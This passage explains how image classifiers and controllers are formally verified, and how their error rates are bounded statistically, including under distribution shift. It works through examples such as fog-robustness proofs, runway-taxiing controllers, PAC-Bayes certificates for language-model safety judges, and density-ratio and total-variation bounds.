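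The generator's last layer made this difficult. It uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, and it needs one sigmoid for each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit or the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph. A verifier can split a ReLU into two straight pieces, but a sigmoid is curved everywhere. Wu and colleagues handled it as follows:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and try to prove the property.
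2. If the verifier finds an apparent counterexample, check whether its values lie on the actual sigmoid curves. If they do, the counterexample is real.
3. If they do not, add bounds made of two line segments that meet on the curve and exclude the false counterexample. Then try again.

The new method adds detail only where a failed proof shows it is necessary. On one pair of digit networks, the largest provable radius averaged 0.104 with lines alone, 0.139 with branch and bound, and 0.157 with the new method.

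They then took the first 100 test images that an ordinarily trained classifier got right and counted how many they could certify within 20 minutes each.

| Dataset | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
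| MNIST | Shear (slanting the digit) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The remaining images include timeouts as well as real failures, so the classifier may be more robust than the counts suggest.

Like certified accuracy for pixel changes, the share of test images certified for a change such as fog limits the error rate on the test images under that change. If a detector is right on 98 percent of clear images and a verifier certifies 84 percent of those for fog up to some radius, fog within that radius cannot raise the error rate above about 18 percent, because 0.98 × 0.84 is about 0.82.

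The radius is hard to interpret, however, because it has no physical unit such as metres of visibility. Wu and colleagues scale it by the spread of the latent variables for each image, so δ = 0.5 means half a standard deviation from the average change. If the latent variables follow the normal distribution assumed in training, a single variable falls within that radius 38 percent of the time, two variables both do so at most 15 percent of the time, and the share shrinks further with more variables. For Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 generator, half of the encoded corruptions lay beyond a radius of 3.9. The two generators differ, so their radii are not directly comparable, but the certified sets probably contain only a small part of the changes the generators learned.

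Knowing the change in advance also helps with training. For sheared digits, Wu and colleagues compared four training methods on a narrower property, that the classifier does not confuse an image with one particular wrong digit. At δ = 0.1, they certified 62.4 percent of images after ordinary training and 86.6 percent after training on generated shears. Two methods that did not use the generator had accuracies of 78.7 and 79.5 percent on sheared test images but certified shares of 37.0 and 73.8 percent, so testing on samples from the set would have missed most of the difference between them.

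The verification competition has a benchmark based on this work, consisting of 72 instances of sheared digits. In the 2026 results reported by Ladner and colleagues, six tools, including α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, settled every instance, producing 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. SuperSimple, which does not use branch and bound, found the same eight counterexamples and 53 of the proofs. The benchmark no longer distinguishes between the best tools, but it covers only one kind of distortion of small black-and-white images. Verifying behaviour under fog in full-size street photographs would require a much larger generator and classifier.

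### Camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre

A geometric model can replace the learned generator when the change is a camera movement. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark uses dense three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes, from which software can compute the view from any camera position. The classifier has to recognise one of 20 kinds of object while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another. The movement is typically limited to 0.00001 metres and the rotation to 0.00025 degrees.

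The benchmark specifies the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, which turns the problem into a standard one with separate limits for each pixel. Proofs within these limits hold for the real movement. However, the limits also allow combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce, so a counterexample may be an image that the camera could never take. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright each settled 99 of the 100 instances, with 93 proofs and six counterexamples.

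That success rate applies to camera movements of up to 0.00001 metres in each direction, about a tenth of the width of a human hair. Each proof covers 0.00002 metres of travel, so certifying one centimetre along a single axis would take 500 such proofs side by side, and certifying a square centimetre would take 250,000. Ordinary vibration moves a camera on a robot or vehicle much further than this limit.

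### Controllers in a closed loop

A vehicle controller's output affects the next camera image because it moves the vehicle, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next. Closed-loop verification therefore analyses the controller together with a model of the vehicle's motion to determine which states the vehicle can reach over time.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network used to steer a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 metres per second. From images taken by a camera on the right wing, the network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. The aircraft must stay on the runway and move towards its centre. These requirements are easy to state in terms of p and θ, but nobody can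 write down which combinations of pixel values look like a runway.

Katz and colleagues trained a generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. It takes p, θ and two latent variables, which account for differences such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view, and returns a camera image. Joined to the controller, it gives a network with four inputs. The motion of the aircraft over a time step Δt follows

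p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

where v is the speed and L = 5 metres is the distance between the front and back wheels. The proof has four steps:

1. Divide the possible values of p and θ into 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network can produce, for any state in the cell and any allowed values of the latent variables.
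3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could enter next.
4. Trace these links from cell to cell. If no chain from a starting cell leads off the runway, the aircraft stays on the runway from every state in that cell.

The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards, probably because it has no time to turn. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

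The proof concerns very small images. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), to make verification tractable, the earlier work reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 by 16, from 216,000 values to 128, and replaced the original generator with a simpler network. The 2026 verification competition used the taxiing network for a related task, proving that its output stays close to a linear formula in each region of states. Nine tools settled all 60 instances.

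Controllers that take camera images as input are still unusual in this field. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual comparison of tools for verifying closed-loop systems. The 2026 comparison included four tools and 12 benchmarks, and in every benchmark the controller receives exact values such as position and speed. One benchmark is a cruise control that has to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved in about three seconds that it does.

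Across 23 instances, CORA proved 14, found violations in seven and left two undecided. One of the proofs, for balancing a pole on a cart, covers 40 percent of the intended starting range in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3 percent of the starting states by volume. On a spacecraft docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew until it was useless because each step's approximation error feeds into the next. Training the controller on whole sets of states can reduce this problem. For a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, CORA needed 2.3 seconds with a controller trained this way and 412 seconds with an ordinarily trained one.

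A benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance shows how much a result can depend on the model of the environment. A network advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow that advice with different accelerations. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA proved that the two aircraft keep their vertical separation if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration. With the same network and starting conditions, CORA found a violation if the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

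### The gap between the model and the environment

All these proofs depend on a model of the environment. They establish properties of the classifier or controller under that model, but not that the model is accurate. For the taxiing aircraft, the generator may fail to reproduce some of the simulator's images, and the simulator's images may differ from a real camera's. The training images show 200 metres of one runway, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. The equations of motion omit wind and skidding.

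A generator can err by producing images that never occur. This causes false alarms, which people can investigate. Wu and colleagues recommend examining each counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator caused it. Katz and colleagues found strange artefacts at the edges of the latent range, so they narrowed it from ±1 to ±0.8.

Missing images are more dangerous because they make the proof easier and leave no counterexample to examine. In the extreme case, a generator that always returned the original image would let a verifier certify every correctly classified image against "fog". Katz and colleagues had a similar problem with one generator, which seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line, and they rejected it.

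They detected the omission by using a verifier to find the nearest image that the generator could produce to each training image, then measuring the distance between the two. The share of training images within a chosen distance is the generator's recall. Images kept out of training would provide a better test. Wong and Kolter calculated a similar error on held-out pairs, and it averaged 0.005 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions and 0.006 for lighting. If the 0.005 is a mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, pixels are typically off by about 0.07, or 18/255.

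In principle, a verifier could account for this error by allowing every pixel of the generated image to change by a further margin β. The proof would then hold for every real image within β of a generated one. Katz and colleagues name this combination as future work. An engineer could check the margin on new pairs of real and generated images. If all of 300 independent pairs fell within it, we could say with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of pairs from the same conditions would fall outside. But current generators are probably too inaccurate for this to work on photographs, because a margin of 18/255 is more than twice the 8/255 at which the best certified CIFAR-10 networks lose much of their accuracy.

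Wong and Kolter also prove that the error becomes small if training brings the autoencoder's loss close to its theoretical minimum, but they note that such networks may not reach that minimum in practice. Wu and colleagues accept that the theorem's conditions may fail, but reply that a mismatch between specification and reality is common in formal verification and often unavoidable. They propose that people inspect the generated images and counterexamples and revise the specification repeatedly, as verification teams in industry already do.

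The reply is convincing where the relevant data exist. Anyone can inspect a stated set of foggy images, and paired photographs can show that it is incomplete, whereas the covariate-shift assumption cannot be tested this way on unlabelled data. But the pairs must come from the conditions in question. For a new scanner, that means scanning the same patients on both machines, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data may be costly. A proof about fog also does not cover snow, and nobody can collect pairs for a change they have not anticipated.

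## Error bounds when conditions stay the same

A proof about foggy images covers only the verified images. Extending any test result to new images from the same source requires an allowance for chance, because the test images may have been unusually easy. Statistical error bounds calculate this allowance. In their basic form, they bound the source risk but not the effect of a shift.

### Bounds from a held-out test set

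Suppose a model has a true error rate of R and its developers test it on n independent cases. Each case is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability R. If the developers observe k errors, they can rule out any value of R that would rarely produce so few. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, turns this idea into a formula. With K for the random number of errors:

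1. For any λ > 0, K ≤ k means the same as e^(−λK) ≥ e^(−λk). Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean, then gives P(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(λk) E[e^(−λK)].
2. Because the cases are independent, the expectation is a product of n equal factors, so P(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(λk) (1 − R + Re^(−λ))ⁿ.
3. For k/n < R, the best choice of λ gives P(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(−n·kl(k/n‖R)). Here kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), a measure of how far apart two error rates are.
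4. Since kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)², the probability is at most e^(−2n(R − k/n)²).
5. Set this equal to δ, the accepted probability of a wrong limit, and solve for R.

The result is the one-sided Hoeffding bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The pedestrian detector made 200 errors on 10,000 cases. With δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.012, so the true error rate is at most about 3.2 percent. Stopping after step 3 and solving for R numerically gives a tighter limit of 2.36 percent.

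The exact binomial bound avoids these approximations. It is about 2.25 percent, the largest error rate at which a model would still make 200 or fewer errors in 10,000 cases at least 5 percent of the time. The Hoeffding bound is looser because it allows for the random variation of a model that errs half the time. Over 10,000 cases, that model's observed error rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for a model that errs 2 percent of the time.

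Langford calls the exact bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because, for any model whose error rate is not too small, the bound fails in exactly a share δ of tests. He warns against the common shortcut of adding two standard deviations to the observed error rate, which gives a limit of zero for a model with no observed errors. The correct limit for such a model is about ln(1/δ)/n, or 0.03 percent after 10,000 cases, which is still far too high for the most demanding safety targets.

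The bound rests on three assumptions:

- **The cases are independent.** Suppose the 10,000 images came from 100 drives, and the detector got either all or none of the images from each drive right. The 200 errors would then amount to two bad drives out of 100, and the exact limit would be 6.2 percent.
- **The test cases come from the distribution of interest.** The limit of 2.25 percent applies only to the old city, so the error rate of 5.6 percent in the city with more night driving does not contradict it.
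- **The developers fixed the model before they saw the test results.** If they tested 20 versions and kept the best, each version had its own chance of a lucky score. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this and raises the Hoeffding allowance from 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points. Reusing one test set for many updates causes the same problem.

### Bounds from the training data

Holding out a test set leaves fewer labelled examples for training, which is a problem when there are only a few hundred. Researchers have looked for bounds that use the training examples themselves. Training error alone is not enough to bound the error on new examples, because a network can reach almost zero training error even on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise.

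One solution is to extend the correction for 20 versions to every model that training could produce. Before seeing the data, the developers assign each possible model h a prior probability π(h), and they allow its individual bound to fail with probability δπ(h). These probabilities add up to at most δ, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(h) ≤ training error of h + √((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

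Langford calls this the Occam's razor bound. It is usually vacuous for large networks. If a network has a million weights of 32 bits each and every setting is equally likely in advance, ln(1/π(h)) is about 22 million. With 60,000 training examples, the bound adds about 1,360 percentage points to the training error.

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single model with a probability distribution ρ over weights. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, the following holds for every ρ at once:

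kl(R̂(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ)) / (n − 1)

- π, the prior, is a distribution over weights that the developers choose without using the training examples.
- ρ, the posterior, is a distribution that they may choose after training.
- R̂(ρ) is the average training error of networks whose weights are drawn at random from ρ.
- R(ρ) is the average true error rate of those networks on the source distribution.
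- KL(ρ‖π) is the average of ln(ρ(w)/π(w)) for weights w drawn from ρ. It is zero if ρ equals π and grows as ρ concentrates on weights that were improbable in advance.

The left-hand side is the measure from step 3, so a computer can solve for the largest possible R(ρ). The bound is tight when a broad range of weights not too far from the prior fits the training data well.

Earlier bounds for deep networks were vacuous because they covered the worst network that an architecture could represent. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, explain that such bounds are typically vacuous unless there are at least as many training examples as weights. On MNIST, a first layer of 72 units is already too large. Dziugaite and Roy also computed state-of-the-art bounds based on the size of the weights, rather than their number, for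 real trained networks, and these were vacuous too.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) started from an ordinarily trained network and gave each weight a normal distribution around its trained value. They then adjusted the means and variances to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. On a two-class version of MNIST, this gave upper limits on the error rate of 16 to 22 percent for networks with far more weights than training examples. A held-out test gave a limit of about 3 percent. The PAC-Bayes limits apply to a randomised network that draws new weights for every prediction, which few developers would deploy.

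Later work narrowed the gap on easy tasks. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, list a 2021 PAC-Bayes bound of about 2.3 percent for a randomised MNIST network whose test error was 1.4 percent. For photographs, a 2022 method based on compressing the network gave much weaker bounds of 58.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 94.6 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

### Certificates for language-model judges

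Companies use language models as judges to decide whether another model's answer is safe to show. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) bound how often such a judge disagrees with the correct safety label. They freeze existing judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and train only a small set of additional parameters, called an adaptor.

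The bound then has to account only for the adaptor. After training, the adaptor's weights are rounded to a few bits each and compressed to a total of |h| bits. The prior gives shorter descriptions a higher probability, so the KL term is at most |h| ln 2, plus a small term for recording the length. The certificate applies to the single judge that a company would deploy, with no randomised weights.

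The most compact of the adaptors, LoRA-GT, can consist of one number per layer and one shared scale. For a judge with 32 layers, this takes 80 bits, compared with 576 if each layer has its own scale. At 80 bits, the KL term is roughly 60, which is 0.08 per example with 792 training examples and 0.0002 with 300,567. The usual adaptor, LoRA, takes 0.8 to 28 million bits on the largest benchmark, and its bounds were vacuous on every benchmark.

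The table shows the results for the judge Qwen3Guard 8B at 95 percent confidence.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certified limit, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

The error bound is less than one percentage point above the test error on BeaverTails, but more than twice the test error on Egida. On Egida, the judge with a certificate also makes over 50% more errors than the judge without one.

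A held-out test is often the better choice. Lamb and colleagues found that it gave tighter bounds once they set aside about 10 percent of the data on the two small benchmarks, or 1 percent on Aegis. A held-out test can also certify the more accurate LoRA judge, because the formula does not depend on the length of the adaptor. Lamb and colleagues object that a held-out bound therefore cannot explain why a model works on new cases. This objection matters for theory, but an operator who only wants a limit on errors can ignore it.

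The certificate holds for a fixed answering model, sampling settings, system prompt (the standing instructions to that model) and mix of user prompts. If any of these changes, the developers have to recompute it on labelled examples from the new conditions. A certificate can cover attacks. Egida consists of attempts to get around safety training, and its certificate covers further attempts from the same distribution. However, attackers who learn how the judge works will probably change their methods, and the certificate does not cover that change.

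The frozen judge must also be independent of the examples used for the certificate. If the judge's original training data included a benchmark, the certificate for that benchmark would be invalid. Lamb and colleagues know of no such overlap, but one could not be detected from the bound.

### Algorithmic stability

Another approach is to ask how much the trained model depends on any single example. A training procedure is stable if replacing one training example changes the model's loss on any case by at most a small amount ε. The average gap between true and training loss is then also at most ε, for the following reason:

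1. Train a model on n examples. Then draw a new example from the same distribution, swap it for one of the n, and train a second model.
2. The original model has never seen the new example, so on average its loss there equals its true risk.
3. The second model was trained on the new example, so on average its loss there equals the training loss. This follows because the old and new examples come from the same distribution and are interchangeable.
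4. The average gap is therefore the average difference between the two models' losses on the new example, which stability limits to ε.

For example, suppose a procedure predicts every future value as the mean of n past values between 0 and 1. Replacing one past value moves the mean by at most 1/n, so if the loss is the distance between prediction and outcome, the average gap is also at most 1/n. With a lookup table of the training examples, however, adding a case can change the prediction for that case from wrong to right, so ε is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

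For ordinary gradient descent, a classical result gives ε ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of all step sizes), where n is the number of training examples and L limits how fast the loss can change with the weights. The bound guarantees less stability as training steps are added, though more examples offset this. The result requires a convex loss with limited curvature and small enough steps, but neural network losses are not convex.

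Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, compute stability instead of deriving it from such conditions. They use Abstract Gradient Training, an existing method that Sosnin and colleagues introduced, which applies the interval arithmetic of network verifiers to the training run. Here the weights vary instead of the input:

1. Start from fixed initial weights and a fixed order of training steps.
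2. At every step, compute limits on the weight changes that could result if someone had replaced up to k of the training examples with arbitrary ones.
3. After the last step, the limits enclose every network that any such dataset could have produced.
4. Run a new example through the network with these ranges in place of single weights. The width of the resulting range of losses limits how much the replacements can matter.

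This describes datasets close to the one observed, but the average gap concerns all datasets that the source could have produced. To connect them, let G_k be the computed stability limit for datasets that differ from the observed one in up to k examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker take B as the largest value of G_k e^(−βk) over all k, which gives distant datasets less weight, and prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

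average gap ≤ B × exp(β√((n/2) ln(1/δ)) + nβ²/8)

With their default β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the correction multiplies B by about 3.9.

The experiments used small networks, and small classifiers attached to frozen image and language models, mostly with about 500 training examples. The new bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other guaranteed bounds. A common approximation that estimates the necessary constants from data often fell below the true gap. However, the new bounds loosen with every added layer and with longer training, because the intervals widen. Limiting how far each example can move the weights keeps the bounds tighter.

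The certified bound is of limited use to an operator. It covers the average gap over many possible training sets, but the operator has one network. A version for the network actually trained multiplies the largest possible difference in loss by about 56 when there are 500 examples. The experiments also measured the training loss, which does not translate directly into an error rate. The tighter version of the method used a further 500 or 1,000 held-out examples. With 1,000 such examples, the Hoeffding bound would put the actual network's error rate at most 3.9 percentage points above the observed rate.

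Step 3 of the stability proof fails under distribution shift because the old and new examples are no longer interchangeable. Changing the learning rate or number of training steps also requires a new certificate, even if the data stay the same.

### Bounds from representation quality

Göring and colleagues use the numbers in a network's last hidden layer, its representation of the input, instead of measuring the complexity of the weights. If images of the same class have similar representations, a nearest-neighbour classifier can label a new image by a vote among the most similar labelled ones.

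They divide the training data into five parts and train five extra networks, each without one part. For any of these, the error rate of the final network is at most the sum of three rates:

- how often the nearest-neighbour classifier is wrong on the omitted part,
- how often it disagrees with the extra network on that part, and
- how often the extra network disagrees with the final network on separate, unlabelled images.

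The sum is a valid limit because the final network can be wrong only if at least one of these events occurs. Each rate comes from examples the extra network did not see, so a held-out bound based on kl accounts for chance. The certificate covers the ordinary network the developers deploy, which is trained on all the labelled data.

| Dataset | Network | Test error | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
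| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | small vision transformer | 12.3% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | small vision transformer | 37.1% | 99.3% |

The individual parts of an error bound can show why the bound is poor. For the transformer on CIFAR-100, the three parts contribute 43.7, 20.2 and 35.4 percentage points. The last figure means that training on four fifths of the data gave a substantially different classifier. In a separate experiment, Göring and colleagues penalised networks for placing images of the same class close together. Training accuracy stayed near 100 percent while test accuracy fell towards chance, which supports their view that this closeness matters for performance on new images.

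Labelling the separate images would again give a much tighter bound. With 10,000 labelled test images, the exact binomial bound for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 is under 5 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for the new method. The new method is useful mainly when unlabelled images are plentiful, labels are scarce and there is enough compute for five extra training runs.

If the network was trained beforehand on other data, only the error of the nearest-neighbour classifier remains to be bounded. A nearest-neighbour classifier using features from DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels, had an error rate of 20.9 percent on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with a certified upper limit of 23.1 percent. The certification is essentially a held-out test with a correction for trying several numbers of neighbours.

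Göring and colleagues also report an error limit of 43.0 percent on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs for the same classes. They describe this as an extension to distribution shift, but they built the classifier from labelled ImageNet-V2 images and tested it on other images from the same collection, so the result is a new certificate that required labelled images from the new conditions. The observed error rate on ImageNet-V2 was 37.5 percent, well above the 23.1 percent certified for the original ImageNet, although part of the increase may be because there were fewer labelled images for comparison.

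## Error bounds when conditions change

The certificate for ImageNet-V2 required labelled photographs from the new collection. An operator preparing to enter a new city usually has only a test result from the old city and perhaps some unlabelled images from the new one. Several inequalities bound the error in the new city by adding an allowance for the shift to the old result. They measure the shift differently, which affects how loose the bound is and whether anyone can compute it.

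For simplicity, we treat the pedestrian detector's observed error rate of 2 percent as its true source risk. A strict calculation would start from the upper limit of 2.25 percent.

### Limits on the density ratio

Under covariate shift, suppose that no input becomes more than B times as frequent. The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) states how much more frequent the input x is in the new conditions. The target risk is the source risk with every case weighted by this ratio, so

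R(f, Q) = E_P[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)] ≤ B × R(f, P)

In the city where night images rise from 10 to 50 percent of the total, they become five times as frequent and daytime images become rarer, so B is 5 and the error rate is at most 10 percent. The actual rate is 5.6 percent. The bound is higher because it allows for the possibility that all 200 test errors happened at night. The night error rate would then be 20 percent and the new overall rate exactly 10 percent.

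Developers who know the weights can calculate the error rate instead of only bounding it. Weighting the 100 daytime errors by 0.56 and the 100 night errors by 5 gives the correct rate of 5.6 percent. The same inequality holds under label shift if no class becomes more than B times as frequent.

Developers can find the weights by counting when there are only two groups, but almost every photograph is unique, so they cannot tell from counts how much more frequent a particular image has become. B also has to hold for images too rare to appear in either sample. Developers therefore need a model of how the mix can change.

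*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to know the exact weights. It studied systems that must answer at least a given share of new questions and get at most a given share of those answers wrong. A method with the exact weights certified 583 of 1,024 simulated settings. A method that estimated the weights, assuming that only the proportions of certain predefined groups had changed, certified eight. A third method, which allowed for every set of weights up to B, certified none. No certificate was false. The paper also proved that when only B is known, no amount of data lets a method match what is possible with exact weights.

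### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over all events A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

"The detector errs" is one such event, so its probability can rise by at most this distance:

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + TV(P, Q)

If the distance is measured over inputs and correct answers together, this inequality holds for every kind of shift. The table compares it with the density-ratio bound for three new cities.

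| New conditions | B | Limit from density ratio | TV | Limit from total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent night images | 2 | 4% | 0.10 | 12% |
| 50 percent night images | 5 | 10% | 0.40 | 42% |
| 1 percent snow, otherwise unchanged | infinite | none | 0.01 | 3% |

For night driving, the total variation bound is much looser because it allows for a detector that always fails at night, even though the old test ruled that out. For snow, the density ratio is infinite because it never snowed in the old city. The total variation bound adds one percentage point, which is enough to cover a detector that fails on every snowy image.

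*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) splits the allowance for distribution shift into two parts: the distance between the old and new input distributions, and the average difference between the old and new correct answers. The second part is zero under covariate shift. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound on how much worse a model trained on source data can do on the target than the best model for the target. This bound counts both parts twice because it compares errors across the two distributions once for each model.

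The distance between the two input distributions is hard to measure. Two samples of a thousand photographs have no image in common whether they come from different cities or the same one, so the lack of overlap doesn't show how far apart the distributions are. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note that finite samples of arbitrary distributions cannot give an accurate estimate of the distance. Comparing how often a few categories occur, such as day and night, gives only a lower bound on the distance, but a valid error bound needs an upper bound.

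### Wasserstein distance

Total variation treats a slightly brighter image as an entirely different one, whereas the Wasserstein distance accounts for how similar the inputs are. It is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing every source input with a target input. For two equally large samples of single numbers, it can be computed by sorting both samples and averaging the absolute differences between values of the same rank.

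Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that L is its Lipschitz constant. If the distributions are at most ρ apart, the average loss can rise by at most L times ρ:

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + ρL

The error count has no finite L, because a tiny change in the image can turn a correct answer into an error. The ramp loss is smoother and avoids this problem. Let m be the score of the correct answer minus the score of the other answer. The ramp loss is 1 when m is zero or less, 1 − m when m is between 0 and 1, and 0 when m is at least 1. It is never lower than the error count, so an upper bound on the average ramp loss is also an upper bound on the error rate.

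For example, suppose the ramp loss averages 4 percent in the old city, m changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, and a new camera moves the images by 0.1 on average. The error rate with the new camera is then at most 4 + 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 9 percent. However, 0.1 is a very short distance for a photograph. Brightening all 150,528 values of an image by 1 percent of their range moves it by about 3.9 in Euclidean distance. A shift of that size would add 194 percentage points to the bound, making it vacuous.

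In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) propose taking the Lipschitz constant L from a network verifier, since bound propagation can supply one. This would combine a proof about the network with a statistical bound on its source risk. But their theorem assumes only covariate shift, which is not enough for the bound to hold. For example, a network that always answers "no pedestrian" has constant scores, so L is 0 and the theorem implies that its error rate can't change. But in a city where twice as many images contain pedestrians, the network makes twice as many errors, even if the correct answer for each image is the same as before.

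The proof mistakenly compares the losses at two nearby inputs as if both had the same label. The inequality holds when the shift leaves every image's label unchanged, as with a change of brightness or a new lens. For other shifts, the inequality needs an extra term for differences between the labels of paired images.

### Training against the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation uses such a distance during training. Instead of minimising the average loss on the training data, it looks for the weights with the lowest loss on the worst distribution within a chosen radius ρ. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) makes this practical by charging a price γ for every unit of change:

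1. Take a training example z₀ and search for the altered example z with the highest value of ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀), where c measures the size of the change.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered example.
3. Repeat for the other training examples.

The highest value found in step 1 is called the surrogate loss, φ(z₀). By definition, ℓ(z) is at most φ(z₀) + γc(z, z₀) for every possible z. If the average change is at most ρ, the average loss is therefore at most

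average surrogate loss + γρ

This certificate covers every distribution within the radius of the training data, but it is valid only if step 1 finds the true maximum. If the loss is smooth and the penalty on changes is large enough, the search has a single peak and gradient steps find it. A smaller penalty allows larger changes, and the search may then stop at a lower peak and make the certificate too optimistic.

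Robust training usually reduces accuracy in ordinary conditions. Suppose the developers can choose between two versions of the detector. Version A, the familiar one, has error rates of 1.1 percent by day and 10 percent at night. Version B has error rates of 3 percent by day and 6 percent at night. In the old city, version A errs on 2 percent of images and version B on 3.3 percent. If the share of night images could rise to 50 percent, the worst-case error rate is 5.6 percent for version A and 4.5 percent for version B. Developers using robust optimisation would then choose version B, although its error rate in the old city is 1.3 percentage points higher. They would choose version A if the share could rise only to 20 percent, and the choice changes at about 32 percent.

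*Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* (2025) defines the price of ambiguity as the relative loss in the best achievable value when the radius grows from zero, and proves that this price never falls as the radius increases. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows the extreme case in a purchasing problem. Demand lies between 0 and 1, each unit bought in advance costs 1, and each missing unit costs 20. The best purchase covers demand 95 percent of the time. But a radius of 1 allows every distribution of demand, so the fully protective choice is to buy the maximum.

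### The domain adaptation inequality

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues looked for a distance that unlabelled data could reveal. Their solution was to ignore differences between the cities that cannot affect the comparison of any two classifiers under consideration. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could produce, each with two possible answers. For every f in H,

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + ½d(P, Q) + λ

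- ½d(P, Q) is the divergence term. For any two classifiers in H, compare how often they disagree in the old conditions with how often they disagree in the new ones. The term is the largest such difference.
- λ is the joint error, the lowest sum of source risk and target risk that any single classifier in H achieves.

The proof uses the classifier h* that achieves this lowest sum:

1. In the new city, f can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where f and h* disagree. The target risk of f is therefore at most the target risk of h* plus the rate of disagreement there.
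2. The rate of disagreement in the new city is at most the rate in the old city plus ½d.
3. In the old city, f and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source risks.
4. Adding these up gives the source risk of f, ½d, and the two risks of h*, which sum to λ.

To estimate the divergence, developers label each image "old" or "new" and train a classifier to predict the label. If its average accuracy on the two groups is a, the estimate of ½d is 2a − 1. Guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 1. In the example, the rule "night images are from the new city" is right for 90 percent of old images and 50 percent of new ones. The average is 70 percent, so the estimate of ½d is 0.4 and the limit is 42 percent plus λ.

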